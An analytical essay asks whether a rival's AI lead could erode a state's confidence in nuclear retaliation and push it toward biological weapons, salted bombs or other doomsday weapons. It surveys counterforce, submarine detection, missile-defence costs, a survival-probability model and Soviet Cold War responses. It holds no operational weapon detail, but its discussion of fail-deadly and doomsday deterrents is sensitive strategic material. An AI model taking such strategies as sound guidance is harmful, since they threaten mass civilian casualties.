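# Weapon Substitution When AI Erodes Confidence in Nuclear Deterrents

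## The question and the terms it needs

Nuclear deterrence works by the threat of retaliation. A government that could destroy a nuclear-armed rival's cities holds back because it expects to lose its own. Artificial intelligence might weaken that expectation, for instance by making hidden missiles easier to find, and the literature on whether it will is growing. Researchers have written much less about whether a state that stopped trusting its nuclear weapons might turn to other means of mass killing, such as biological or chemical weapons. Treaties ban these weapons, and they can be much harder to control.

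A hypothetical state has 300 warheads on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Its intelligence service reports that within five years, a rival well ahead in AI may be able to find nearly all of them, destroy most before launch and shoot down the rest. The report may be wrong, but the leaders have to decide now because any remedy takes years. They could build more missiles, hide them better, bargain with the rival or try to sabotage its AI. They could also start work on a biological weapon, and the question is whether they would.

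### Second strikes and counterforce

A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends on how many warheads would survive the attack and reach their targets, so a large arsenal in the open may deter less than a small one that nobody can find.

A *counterforce strike* is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what a successful strike requires. The attacker must find and sink the submarines, catch the mobile launchers, land a direct or nearly direct hit on every silo, and intercept any missiles it fails to destroy. It must also prevent *launch on warning*, which means retaliating when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. The attacker must do all of this on the same day, without a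 full rehearsal.

The attacker has little margin for error. If the strike destroys 95 percent of the 300 warheads, 15 are left. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Experts disagree about the value of an imperfect strike. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that a strike that leaves a tenth of a large arsenal intact has failed, because that tenth would still devastate the attacker. The other view, long reflected in US policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an imperfect strike has value. If the rival's planners hold the second view, the state with 300 warheads has reason to worry well before anyone can disarm it completely.

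A deterrent can also fail with its warheads intact. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke on the same podcast, said an adversary could disable the networks that carry the launch order or build missile defences strong enough to stop the retaliation. The way a deterrent fails affects which weapons could replace it. For example, a weapon that can evade missile defences would not help a government whose orders no longer reach its forces.

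*Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) is the condition in which two rivals both have a second-strike capability and each recognises that both have it, a requirement that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) includes in its definition. MAD can therefore weaken when beliefs change, even if every missile still works. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about AI, arguing that the mere impression that an adversary could find one's weapons might be enough to undermine MAD.

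### The other weapons and the law

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covers weapons that behave very differently once used. The most important difference for deterrence is *controllability*, meaning how far the owner can decide whether, when, where and on whom a weapon acts, and can stop it. Nuclear weapons are fairly controllable because the owner chooses the target and the moment, although fallout drifts and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

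Chemical weapons poison people, usually within minutes or hours. The harm is roughly limited to where the wind carries the agent, and masks and protective suits reduce it. These limits make chemical weapons comparatively controllable, but also a weak substitute for nuclear weapons in threatening a whole country, since killing on a nuclear scale would take enormous quantities.

Biological weapons cause disease, and how far the harm extends depends largely on whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax rarely does, so an attack with it would sicken only people who breathed in or touched the agent, over days or weeks. An attack with a contagious agent such as smallpox could kill many more people than the attacker directly exposed, in the target country, in neutral countries and eventually in the attacker's own. Harm to the user's own people, forces or allies is called *blowback*.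 Biberman, in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, notes that experts have long thought biological weapons more likely to hurt their users than their targets. When President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

Biological weapons also act slowly. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that the delay before symptoms appear and the ease of denial make it hard to establish who attacked. That would suit a covert attacker, but a state trying to deter needs its enemy to know in advance whose weapon it would face.

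One nuclear device, the *salted bomb*, belongs in this group. It contains material that increases its radioactive fallout, and its owner cannot control where the fallout lands after the bomb explodes.

Biological and chemical weapons fall under separate treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them. Research on vaccines and other defences remains legal. The article that sets out the ban does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed in war, but members agreed in 1996 that the convention covers it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, explicitly bans use as well as development, production, stockpiling and transfer. It requires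 members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and a standing body of inspectors checks that they comply. The BWC has no inspectors, and in their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif say that this lack of inspection, together with how much of biology has both peaceful and military uses, makes it very hard to know what states are doing.

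Neither treaty has an exception for deterrence, so a stockpile that its owner never meant to use would still be a violation. A member of either may withdraw on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and a government that had lost its nuclear deterrent could plausibly claim this. Israel has ratified neither treaty, and North Korea has not joined the CWC. The other nuclear-armed states belong to both.

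### The argument in five premises

Call a state well behind a rival in AI, and in the military technology AI helps produce, a *lagging power*. The argument that such a state would move from nuclear weapons to less controllable ones runs as follows:

1. A rival's AI lead makes the lagging power's leaders doubt that they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
2. They cannot restore that ability, or will not, by nuclear, diplomatic or other means.
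3. They then treat another weapon as a replacement.
4. That weapon can do the deterrent's job, or they believe it can.
5. They can build it and keep it despite the technical, legal and political barriers.

The argument depends on the second premise more than it may seem to, because there are many other remedies. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, decoy vehicles and faster launchers, none of which needs advanced AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that handing launch decisions to a machine might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. That would be alarming, but the deterrent would still be nuclear. The argument holds only if leaders find remedies like these insufficient, too expensive or more dangerous than a biological program.

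The third premise is about motive, which is easy to misjudge. *Substitution* means acquiring or expanding one weapon because another no longer serves its purpose or cannot be obtained. A *complement* is a weapon held alongside another for a different purpose, so that having one does not reduce demand for the other. A state might keep chemical weapons to discourage chemical attack (an *in-kind deterrent*) and nuclear weapons to guarantee its survival. If it enlarged both arsenals during a tense decade, the timing would look like substitution even though neither weapon had replaced the other. So a biological program that starts soon after a nuclear scare proves little without evidence of what the leaders thought the new weapon was for.

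Belief also matters to the fourth premise. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, writing in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, argue that pathogens capable of causing a pandemic are too uncontrollable to have any value, even as a deterrent. Even if they are right, a frightened government could conclude the opposite and build the weapon, and the danger to everyone else would be much the same.

The last two premises fit together awkwardly, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, while a banned weapon is safest when kept secret. A lagging power would probably have to hide its program until the weapon was ready and then reveal it, accepting the sanctions and military risk that followed.

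### Who has made the argument

Very few people have set out the whole chain of reasoning in public. The two clearest statements of it are online essays, and only one gives the idea more than a couple of sentences. Work in other languages or inside governments may go further.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, briefly raises weapon substitution while discussing missile defence. It argues that even a perfect shield would not stop a warhead delivered by torpedo or smuggling. It adds that a "truly desperate" state could go further and rely on fail-deadly arrangements, in which an attack on the state would itself set off a catastrophe. Its examples are a huge salted bomb detonated on home soil, an engineered biological weapon, and "other uncontainable symmetric weapons", meaning ones that would hurt both sides.

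The essay's main conclusion is that nuclear weapons mostly buy time, which a state can use to develop its own AI and strengthen its retaliatory forces. China could probably do this, partly by investing in "novel WMDs". Russia, with almost no AI industry, would decline as its economy became obsolete, perhaps to the point of political collapse. If that forecast for Russia is right, substituting another weapon, such as a pathogen, would not address the economic cause of its decline.

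The fullest version is Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long technical essay from 2026. Pimpale imagines the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI, and considers four ways the other could respond: a nuclear build-up, "doomsday weapons", treaties, and attacks on the leader's AI. Doomsday weapons are the last resort. Pimpale reasons that if the leader's missile defences become too good, the lagging state can accept less control and selectivity and choose a weapon that kills indiscriminately. The candidates are salted bombs and biological weapons, because anything more exotic would require advanced AI.

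In Pimpale's first candidate, the lagging power would detonate the bombs on territory it controlled and wind would carry the fallout to the enemy, so no missile would have to get past any defence. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the country that built the bombs would suffer far more than its rival. Deaths in the leading country might range from tens of thousands to millions, depending on how many bombs went off and how well people protected themselves. Pimpale thinks a threat on that scale could deter, but he acknowledges that the bombs, like missile silos now, could be destroyed by a fast enough strike before they went off.

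His other doubts also apply to biological weapons. Third countries would have everything to lose from such weapons and might respond with sanctions. Once the leading power knew of the threat, it could prepare, so the weapon would lose value over time. And a military laboratory racing to produce a credible deterrent might have a leak. He withheld the subsection on biological weapons, so his published essay does not analyze the weapon that matters most to the hypothesis. His shorter article on the same danger, published in June 2026, lists a larger arsenal, action against the AI gap, and negotiation as the defender's options, but not doomsday weapons.

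Other works discuss both parts of the argument without connecting them. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents two possibilities as alternatives, that very advanced AI will alter the nuclear balance or that it will mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. The argument for substitution requires both, because the first gives a state the motive and the second makes the means easier to get. Rendall and colleagues mention AI-designed biological weapons in one sentence and the loss of nuclear deterrents in the next, but treat them as separate worries.

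Specialists on biological weapons come closer to the question. Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, list deterrence among the reasons a state might want such weapons, possibly as a cheaper and more accessible option than nuclear ones. This is the old idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb", which describes a government that never had nuclear weapons. The lagging power has them but has lost confidence in them, and whether the same reasoning applies to it is an open question. Paxton warns in the same volume that the field has no well-grounded account of why states seek biological weapons.

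### Could happen, or would probably happen

Two claims tend to run together here. One is that some lagging power might respond in this way. The other is that this is how lagging powers are likely to respond. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far apart they are. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. At even odds for each premise the figure drops to about 3 percent. Substitution would then be a poor prediction about any particular state. But if five states were in that position, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of them took this path would be about 15 percent. (A single rival's lead would frighten them all at once, so the decisions would not really be independent, and the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

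A fifteen percent chance is high when the weapon might be contagious, so the weaker claim matters even if the stronger one is false. The two claims also need different evidence. One well-documented case of a government turning to a less controllable weapon because it had lost confidence in its nuclear forces would be strong evidence that this can happen. To show that it is the likely response, we would have to compare it with everything else nuclear-armed states have done when their deterrents looked weak. Pimpale, who takes doomsday weapons more seriously than almost anyone else writing on the subject, still thinks the lagging power's best course would probably be a treaty, even on painful terms.

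## How AI could weaken confidence in nuclear retaliation

A government might lose confidence in its nuclear weapons because a rival's AI had made a disarming strike possible, or because it feared such a strike when one was still impossible. Either would satisfy the first premise. Most of the technical literature covers only whether a strike could succeed, but fear of one is enough to lead a government to start a weapons program.

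A disarming strike combines several tasks, from finding submarines to intercepting the last missiles, and AI would help with some far more than others.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly listen for them, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might help by combining weak evidence from many sensors, including sonar, detectors that pick up a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and satellite radar that may show a moving submarine's faint wake. Pimpale also discusses satellites with lidar, which measures depth using pulses of light. Some lidar frequencies can detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres, which is within normal operating depths, but only in clear weather. Satellites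 would detect each submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it between detections, and today's drones struggle to operate on their own.

Winter-Levy doubts that all this would make the ocean transparent. He thinks exposing even part of it would take an enormous number of drones, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also mislead sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least twenty years. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay close to home, where their own sensor networks could help protect them. The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote the main sceptical chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, passes on a more eccentric proposal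 that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

AI seems more likely to help an attacker on land. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and engineers could train software to recognise Chinese launchers using photographs of military parades in Beijing. In most public models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Narrowing that area would let the attacker use fewer of its limited supply of warheads.

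Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, goes further than most in arguing that AI, combined with space sensors, drones, computer vision and hacked phones, already lets militaries track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. His main example is American car insurers that track customers' driving through a phone app. The example shows how much a pattern of movement reveals, but those customers installed the app in return for a discount, whereas a missile crew would try to mislead whoever was tracking it.

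Crews have traditionally moved launchers at night or under cloud, but radar satellites can see through both. Tunnels and decoys still work, and in a crisis a state could attack the satellites and move its launchers during the gap in coverage. These measures don't protect launchers in garrison. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers there in peacetime, so the only hidden targets in a surprise attack would be the few submarines at sea. This weakness has little to do with AI. A worried government could reduce it by keeping more launchers on the road, though this would increase the risk of accidents and might alarm its rival.

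### Silos, warning and command

Missile silos are in known locations, and missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War. Pimpale expects further improvement to reduce the average miss to a few metres, which would let an attacker use very small warheads. He estimates that deaths from a strike on the silos could fall from millions to tens of thousands. The main effect would be political, because leaders who would never order an attack that killed millions might consider one that killed tens of thousands.

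Silo-based missiles can launch faster than any others, so an attacker must also hit them before the defender can order a launch. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to Pimpale, while leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order a response. An attack on silos further from the sea would take longer. These missiles do not depend on AI, but AI might add a cyberattack that delays the warning or makes officers distrust it. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a warning system outright.

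AI's effect on nuclear command systems is harder to judge. The American system for warning leaders and passing on their orders has more than 150 components, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. AI can do little to make those bunkers more vulnerable, but it might find a flaw in the software that carries a launch order. Rendall and colleagues warn that the procedures the superpowers developed over decades were not designed for an adversary with very advanced AI. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way to attack command systems. But an attacker would probably need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and could not test its malware on the real target without appearing to start a war.

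Even a successful attack on nuclear command might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the leadership. Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the warheads themselves are primitive and connected to no network, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib see more danger in the systems that transmit orders and in the American president's sole authority to launch.

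### Missile defence and the cost of winning

An attacker with good missile defences does not have to hit every target, so Pimpale says that missile defence makes such an attack viable, but that present defences are nowhere near good enough. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage eleven. Even then, assuming independent misses, at least one of the eleven would have a more than one-in-three chance of getting through.

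Interceptors in orbit could attack climbing missiles before they release their warheads and decoys. President Trump's Golden Dome program, announced in January 2025, includes plans for such interceptors. But at any given moment, most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. Engineers call the share within reach of a particular missile the *absentee ratio*. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes how the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller used it to size a constellation against Soviet missile fields. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that being sure of stopping one Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile, would take over 1,600 interceptors, and that a missile that climbs faster would take far more.

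Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, they could stop roughly sixty Hwasong-18s launched together from the same area. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, but it would not stop a large, intact arsenal.

He thinks a superpower could afford such a system because of the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender is at a disadvantage because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar the other side spends on missiles. Now suppose AI automates most of the design, testing, paperwork and management behind the interceptors, and their price falls to $100,000. If the lagging power's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender, whose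 interceptors now cost a tenth as much as the missiles they stop.

In this example the interceptor's price falls by a factor of a hundred, but the same article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten, by the mid-2030s. (Pimpale's longer essay has the plural, "orders of magnitude".) A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Equal prices would still be a huge change from today and would favour the richer country, though cheap decoys would shift the advantage back towards the missile.

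Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on sales and administration. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects production to become that much cheaper, since it involves a lot of engineering and some components are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. An order for 100,000 interceptors would probably bring such prices down even without AI.

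The argument also assumes that only one side's costs fall. This is reasonable for Russia but much less so for China, whose missiles would also get cheaper if its AI were only months behind.

Better missile defenses would not rule out nuclear retaliation, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place, hoping that the prospect of a *nuclear winter*, a severe disruption of the climate, would deter everyone. This deterrent would be cruder and less controllable, and would use only weapons the state already had.

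### Why success would have to be nearly perfect

Fearon's main objection is about the operation as a whole. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work together the first time, and nobody can run a realistic test. He does not see how even a very capable AI could give a reliable probability of success, because it would have no data from comparable attacks. A simulation can help, but its results depend on assumptions about an enemy who is hiding things. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some of the required *sensor fusion*, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture, may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

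The defender can also make its launchers harder to find by adding decoys or by moving the launchers at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. AI may even help the defender design better deceptions.

Building new systems also takes time. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous, and a rival could add warheads during those years. Pimpale allows two to five years between a sufficient AI lead and the ability to strike. He accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of development, however capable the AI, but he thinks the leader could still answer each countermeasure faster than the laggard could devise the next.

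That reply is convincing where the contest is mostly about software, such as recognising a decoy in a satellite image, but less so where the defender can respond with a net, a tunnel or another truck. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the disagreement depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, the threatened state might not adapt in time and could be temporarily vulnerable. Even then, armed forces would need time to absorb the technology, and Perry World House (2026) argues that how quickly they do so matters more than the pace of AI progress.

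Finally, a leader would have to trust the AI enough to order a strike. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and questions whether the president would believe it and launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, which prompted the military to prepare to intercept it by force. The incident gives leaders a reason to doubt AI, but it also suggests that officials may act on AI output even if they distrust it in principle.

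### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the few weapons that survive. Suppose a state has N launchers with one missile each. Let *s* be the chance that a launcher survives the first strike, *r* the chance that its missile then works, and *d* the chance that the enemy intercepts it. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that no missile arrives is

(1 − s·r·(1 − d))^N

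Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, the missiles work 80 percent of the time, and the attacker's defence stops half of those that work. If each launcher has a 20 percent chance of surviving a first strike, each missile has an 8 percent chance of arriving. Eight arrive on average, and the attacker has about a 0.02 percent chance of escaping retaliation entirely. If each launcher's chance of surviving is only 2 percent, the average drops to 0.8 and the attacker's chance of escaping rises to about 45 percent. An attacker would therefore have to destroy nearly all the launchers to have a substantial chance of escaping retaliation.

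Now add a 30 percent chance that command fails completely, so that no surviving missile ever receives its order.

| Launchers | Share that survives | Chance that command fails | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0% | 8 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 5.6 | 30% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 | 2% | 30% | 0.56 | 61% |
| 200 | 2% | 0% | 1.6 | 20% |
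| 200 | 2% | 30% | 1.1 | 44% |

In the second row, the chance of no retaliation rises from almost nothing to 30 percent, even though an average of 5.6 missiles still arrive, because a shared failure disables the whole force at once. If the average had fallen to 5.6 because the attacker destroyed a few more launchers, the chance of no retaliation would be only about 0.3 percent, since independent losses tend to even out across a large force.

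Buying more missiles therefore solves only part of the problem. If the launch order gets through, doubling the force in the 2 percent case cuts the chance of no retaliation from 45 to 20 percent. But while the command problem remains, that chance can't fall below 30 percent, however many launchers are added. Reducing it further requires a second way to send the order, or people authorized to launch without one.

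Putting many missiles in one place has a similar effect. Suppose the 100 missiles were on four submarines, each with a 20 percent chance of survival. Eight missiles would still arrive on average, but there would be about a 41 percent chance of losing all four boats, in which case none would arrive. Real submarines should survive much more often than that. Still, a small fleet depends heavily on the enemy having no general method of finding submarines, because a breakthrough in detection would threaten every boat at once.

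### Which states are most exposed

A state's exposure depends on its rival as well as its own forces. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt an AI-enabled disarming strike by the mid-2030s. The clearest candidates for the lagging power are therefore Russia, China and North Korea, each with the United States as its rival. If China took the lead, the United States would also be a candidate.

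North Korea looks the most vulnerable. Its arsenal is small, and Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single long-range missile. Winter-Levy describes a possible American system, costing around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, that might block all of North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. However, Seoul is close enough for North Korea to hit with conventional missiles, so a shield over the United States would not remove all the danger of attacking North Korea.

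China has about 600 warheads according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and a less developed mix of submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles. But it has its own AI industry. Pimpale estimated in 2026 that the American lead was about seven months, which leaves the United States little time to build 100,000 interceptors before China adapts. Russia's arsenal is large and varied, and would be very hard to destroy today, but Pimpale expects its military to depend on openly available AI models several years behind the best. Russia would therefore probably fall further behind and have fewer ways to catch up.

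Pakistan's position is less obvious because its main rival, India, has no leading AI industry either. The danger would come from AI technology that India bought or received from a partner. Pakistan already has reason to worry about more ordinary weapons. Indian aircraft struck deep inside its territory in May 2025, and Daryl Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the conflict. India, in turn, has to worry about China, which is well ahead of it in AI.

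Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt Britain more than it would hurt a country with several kinds of launcher. France also relies heavily on submarines. Both countries worry most about nuclear threats from Russia, which is unlikely to make that breakthrough first. Israel has no nuclear-armed enemy that is close to leading in AI.

These governments are planning with fewer agreed limits than before. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. The five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific for the third time. Perry World House describes governments as investing in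 deterrence rather than cooperation.

Adding warheads is perhaps the simplest remedy for a Russia worried about its ability to retaliate, and now that New START has ended, it can do so without breaking a treaty. But the United States can add warheads too, and no treaty limits how many interceptors it puts in orbit, so both sides now have more reason to plan for the worst.

### Doubt without a disarmed arsenal

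The sceptics make a strong case that no leader could be confident of a clean first strike. This does less to refute the first premise than it seems to, because odds that deter an attacker can still alarm the defender. If 2 percent of launchers survive and there is a 45 percent chance that no warhead arrives, the attacker has a 55 percent chance of losing at least one city, which would be a reckless gamble in almost any circumstances. But the defender still faces a 45 percent chance that the weapon meant to guarantee its survival will fail.

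A calm defender might reason that 55 percent is more than enough, because deterrence depends on the attacker's fear. Governments that faced this choice during the Cold War did not always reason calmly.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A large constellation of interceptors is hard to hide, so a rival can watch it grow and respond, but better software for analysing existing satellite images produces nothing a rival could photograph. Winter-Levy worries that a state might not notice such a breakthrough. A state might also suspect a breakthrough that never happened and be unable to rule it out.

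Other writers treat belief itself as a cause. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state convinced its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which the gap between technological progress and beliefs about it affects how much risk countries will take in bringing AI into nuclear forces. All three are about war or AI in nuclear forces. A secret weapons program would be a slower response to the fear that a deterrent will fail, and a leader might find it easier to approve than a nuclear attack.

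No nuclear-armed government appears to have said publicly that AI has made it doubt its ability to retaliate. This silence is weak evidence that governments have no such doubts, because admitting them would weaken the deterrent. The nearest statements come from people close to government, such as John Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's AI could "erode confidence" in a state's ability to retaliate if that AI could reliably locate submerged missile submarines.

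In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, list "breakthroughs that prevent the US from responding to attack" among the ways deterrence could fail. They doubt that the United States could repair its existing forces fast enough. Work on the first of its new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade. They are also unsure whether any modification would protect today's systems against weaknesses that AI might find.

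They think the "safer bet" is to prepare many different means of attack. They say the United States has developed a broad range of options that it chose not to deploy, and that an enemy could not defeat these in the same way as the present deterrent. AI would help find more such options. They acknowledge that preparing them could start a destabilising arms race.

These are the views of three researchers, not American policy. They do not name the options, and nothing in the paper suggests biological or chemical weapons. But they fear that AI could defeat the existing deterrent, doubt that anyone could repair it in time, and conclude that the United States, which by Pimpale's estimate is ahead in AI, should have other weapons ready.

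## What nuclear states did when their deterrents looked vulnerable

Several nuclear-armed states have already feared that a rival could take away their ability to retaliate. AI caused none of those scares, but a power lagging in AI would have much the same fear. Those governments' responses are therefore the best available test of the second premise.

### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

By the early 1980s the United States was building more accurate missiles and preparing to station some in Europe, where they could hit Soviet targets with very little warning. On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on shooting down ballistic missiles. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of a senior Soviet official, argues that Moscow saw all of this as a single effort to change the nuclear balance.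 Moscow worried that a US first strike would leave so few Soviet missiles that even a mediocre defense could stop them.

Accounts differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers in a speech that their "main objective" was to spot preparations for a nuclear attack (National Security Archive, 2018). *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, includes two later recollections. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Marshal Sergei Akhromeev on the General Staff, could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis. But Akhromeev himself said that nobody had considered war imminent.

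In the same collection, Viktor Surikov, who had spent thirty years building and testing missiles, said the best-informed Soviet leaders did not believe that their missiles, launchers and communications could absorb an attack and respond effectively, "if at all". He said they therefore planned to strike first. Akhromeev disagreed, saying that a decision would have taken so long that the Soviet Union could only have responded to an attack. Both accounts are recollections, but if Surikov is even roughly right, some Soviet leaders doubted that they could retaliate effectively, so the first premise held for them without AI.

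One Soviet answer was Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system, first tested in 1984. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker.

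So a person still made the final decision. Surikov said he had designed a version in which the sensors alone would trigger the rockets that sent out the launch order. Two senior officials approved it, but Akhromeev, the top Soviet military officer, rejected it on another general's advice. The Soviet government was worried enough to consider fully automatic retaliation.

The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent. Nicholas Thompson, who described the system in *Wired*, explains in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that the Soviets were secretive and feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. He also reports that they built it partly "to deter themselves", because a leader who trusted it to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was real. Two Soviet insiders gave him this explanation, and they may have wanted to make the system look good.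 Perimeter also created a new danger, and RAND treats a false indication of attack from it as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

### How Moscow planned to beat missile defence

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, one on ground-based missile defence and the other on space weapons, to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Podvig found that many of the projects were older than the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), although the programs appeared to be a direct response to it. The space laser Skif, for example, dated from 1976. The defence industry had used SDI to get money and support for things it already wanted to build.

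The cheaper and more serious response came later. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to get through an American missile defence, and by July 1987 it had detailed plans. Engineers would shorten the time missiles' engines burned, spin the missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, add decoys, and harden silos. They also studied giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. A companion program would attack the defence's satellites.

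Most of these measures used proven technology, and the Soviet Union never had to deploy the missile countermeasures. It had planned them in case arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their own arsenal. Akhromeev likewise told Hines and colleagues that Moscow could find cheap ways to counter SDI, although doing so would undermine stability.

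The Soviets also had plenty of time. One of their commissions had concluded that even prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, and their next generation of missiles, which could carry the countermeasures, was due in the mid-1990s.

None of the responses Podvig describes is biological. This is only weak evidence that nobody considered a biological response, because the Soviet biological program was among the state's most closely guarded secrets.

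### Russia after the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. One of Russia's early responses was a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. The Soviet Union had begun the project in 1987 and flown the glider twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, this time presenting it as an answer to American missile defence, and put it into service in 2019 under the name Avangard.

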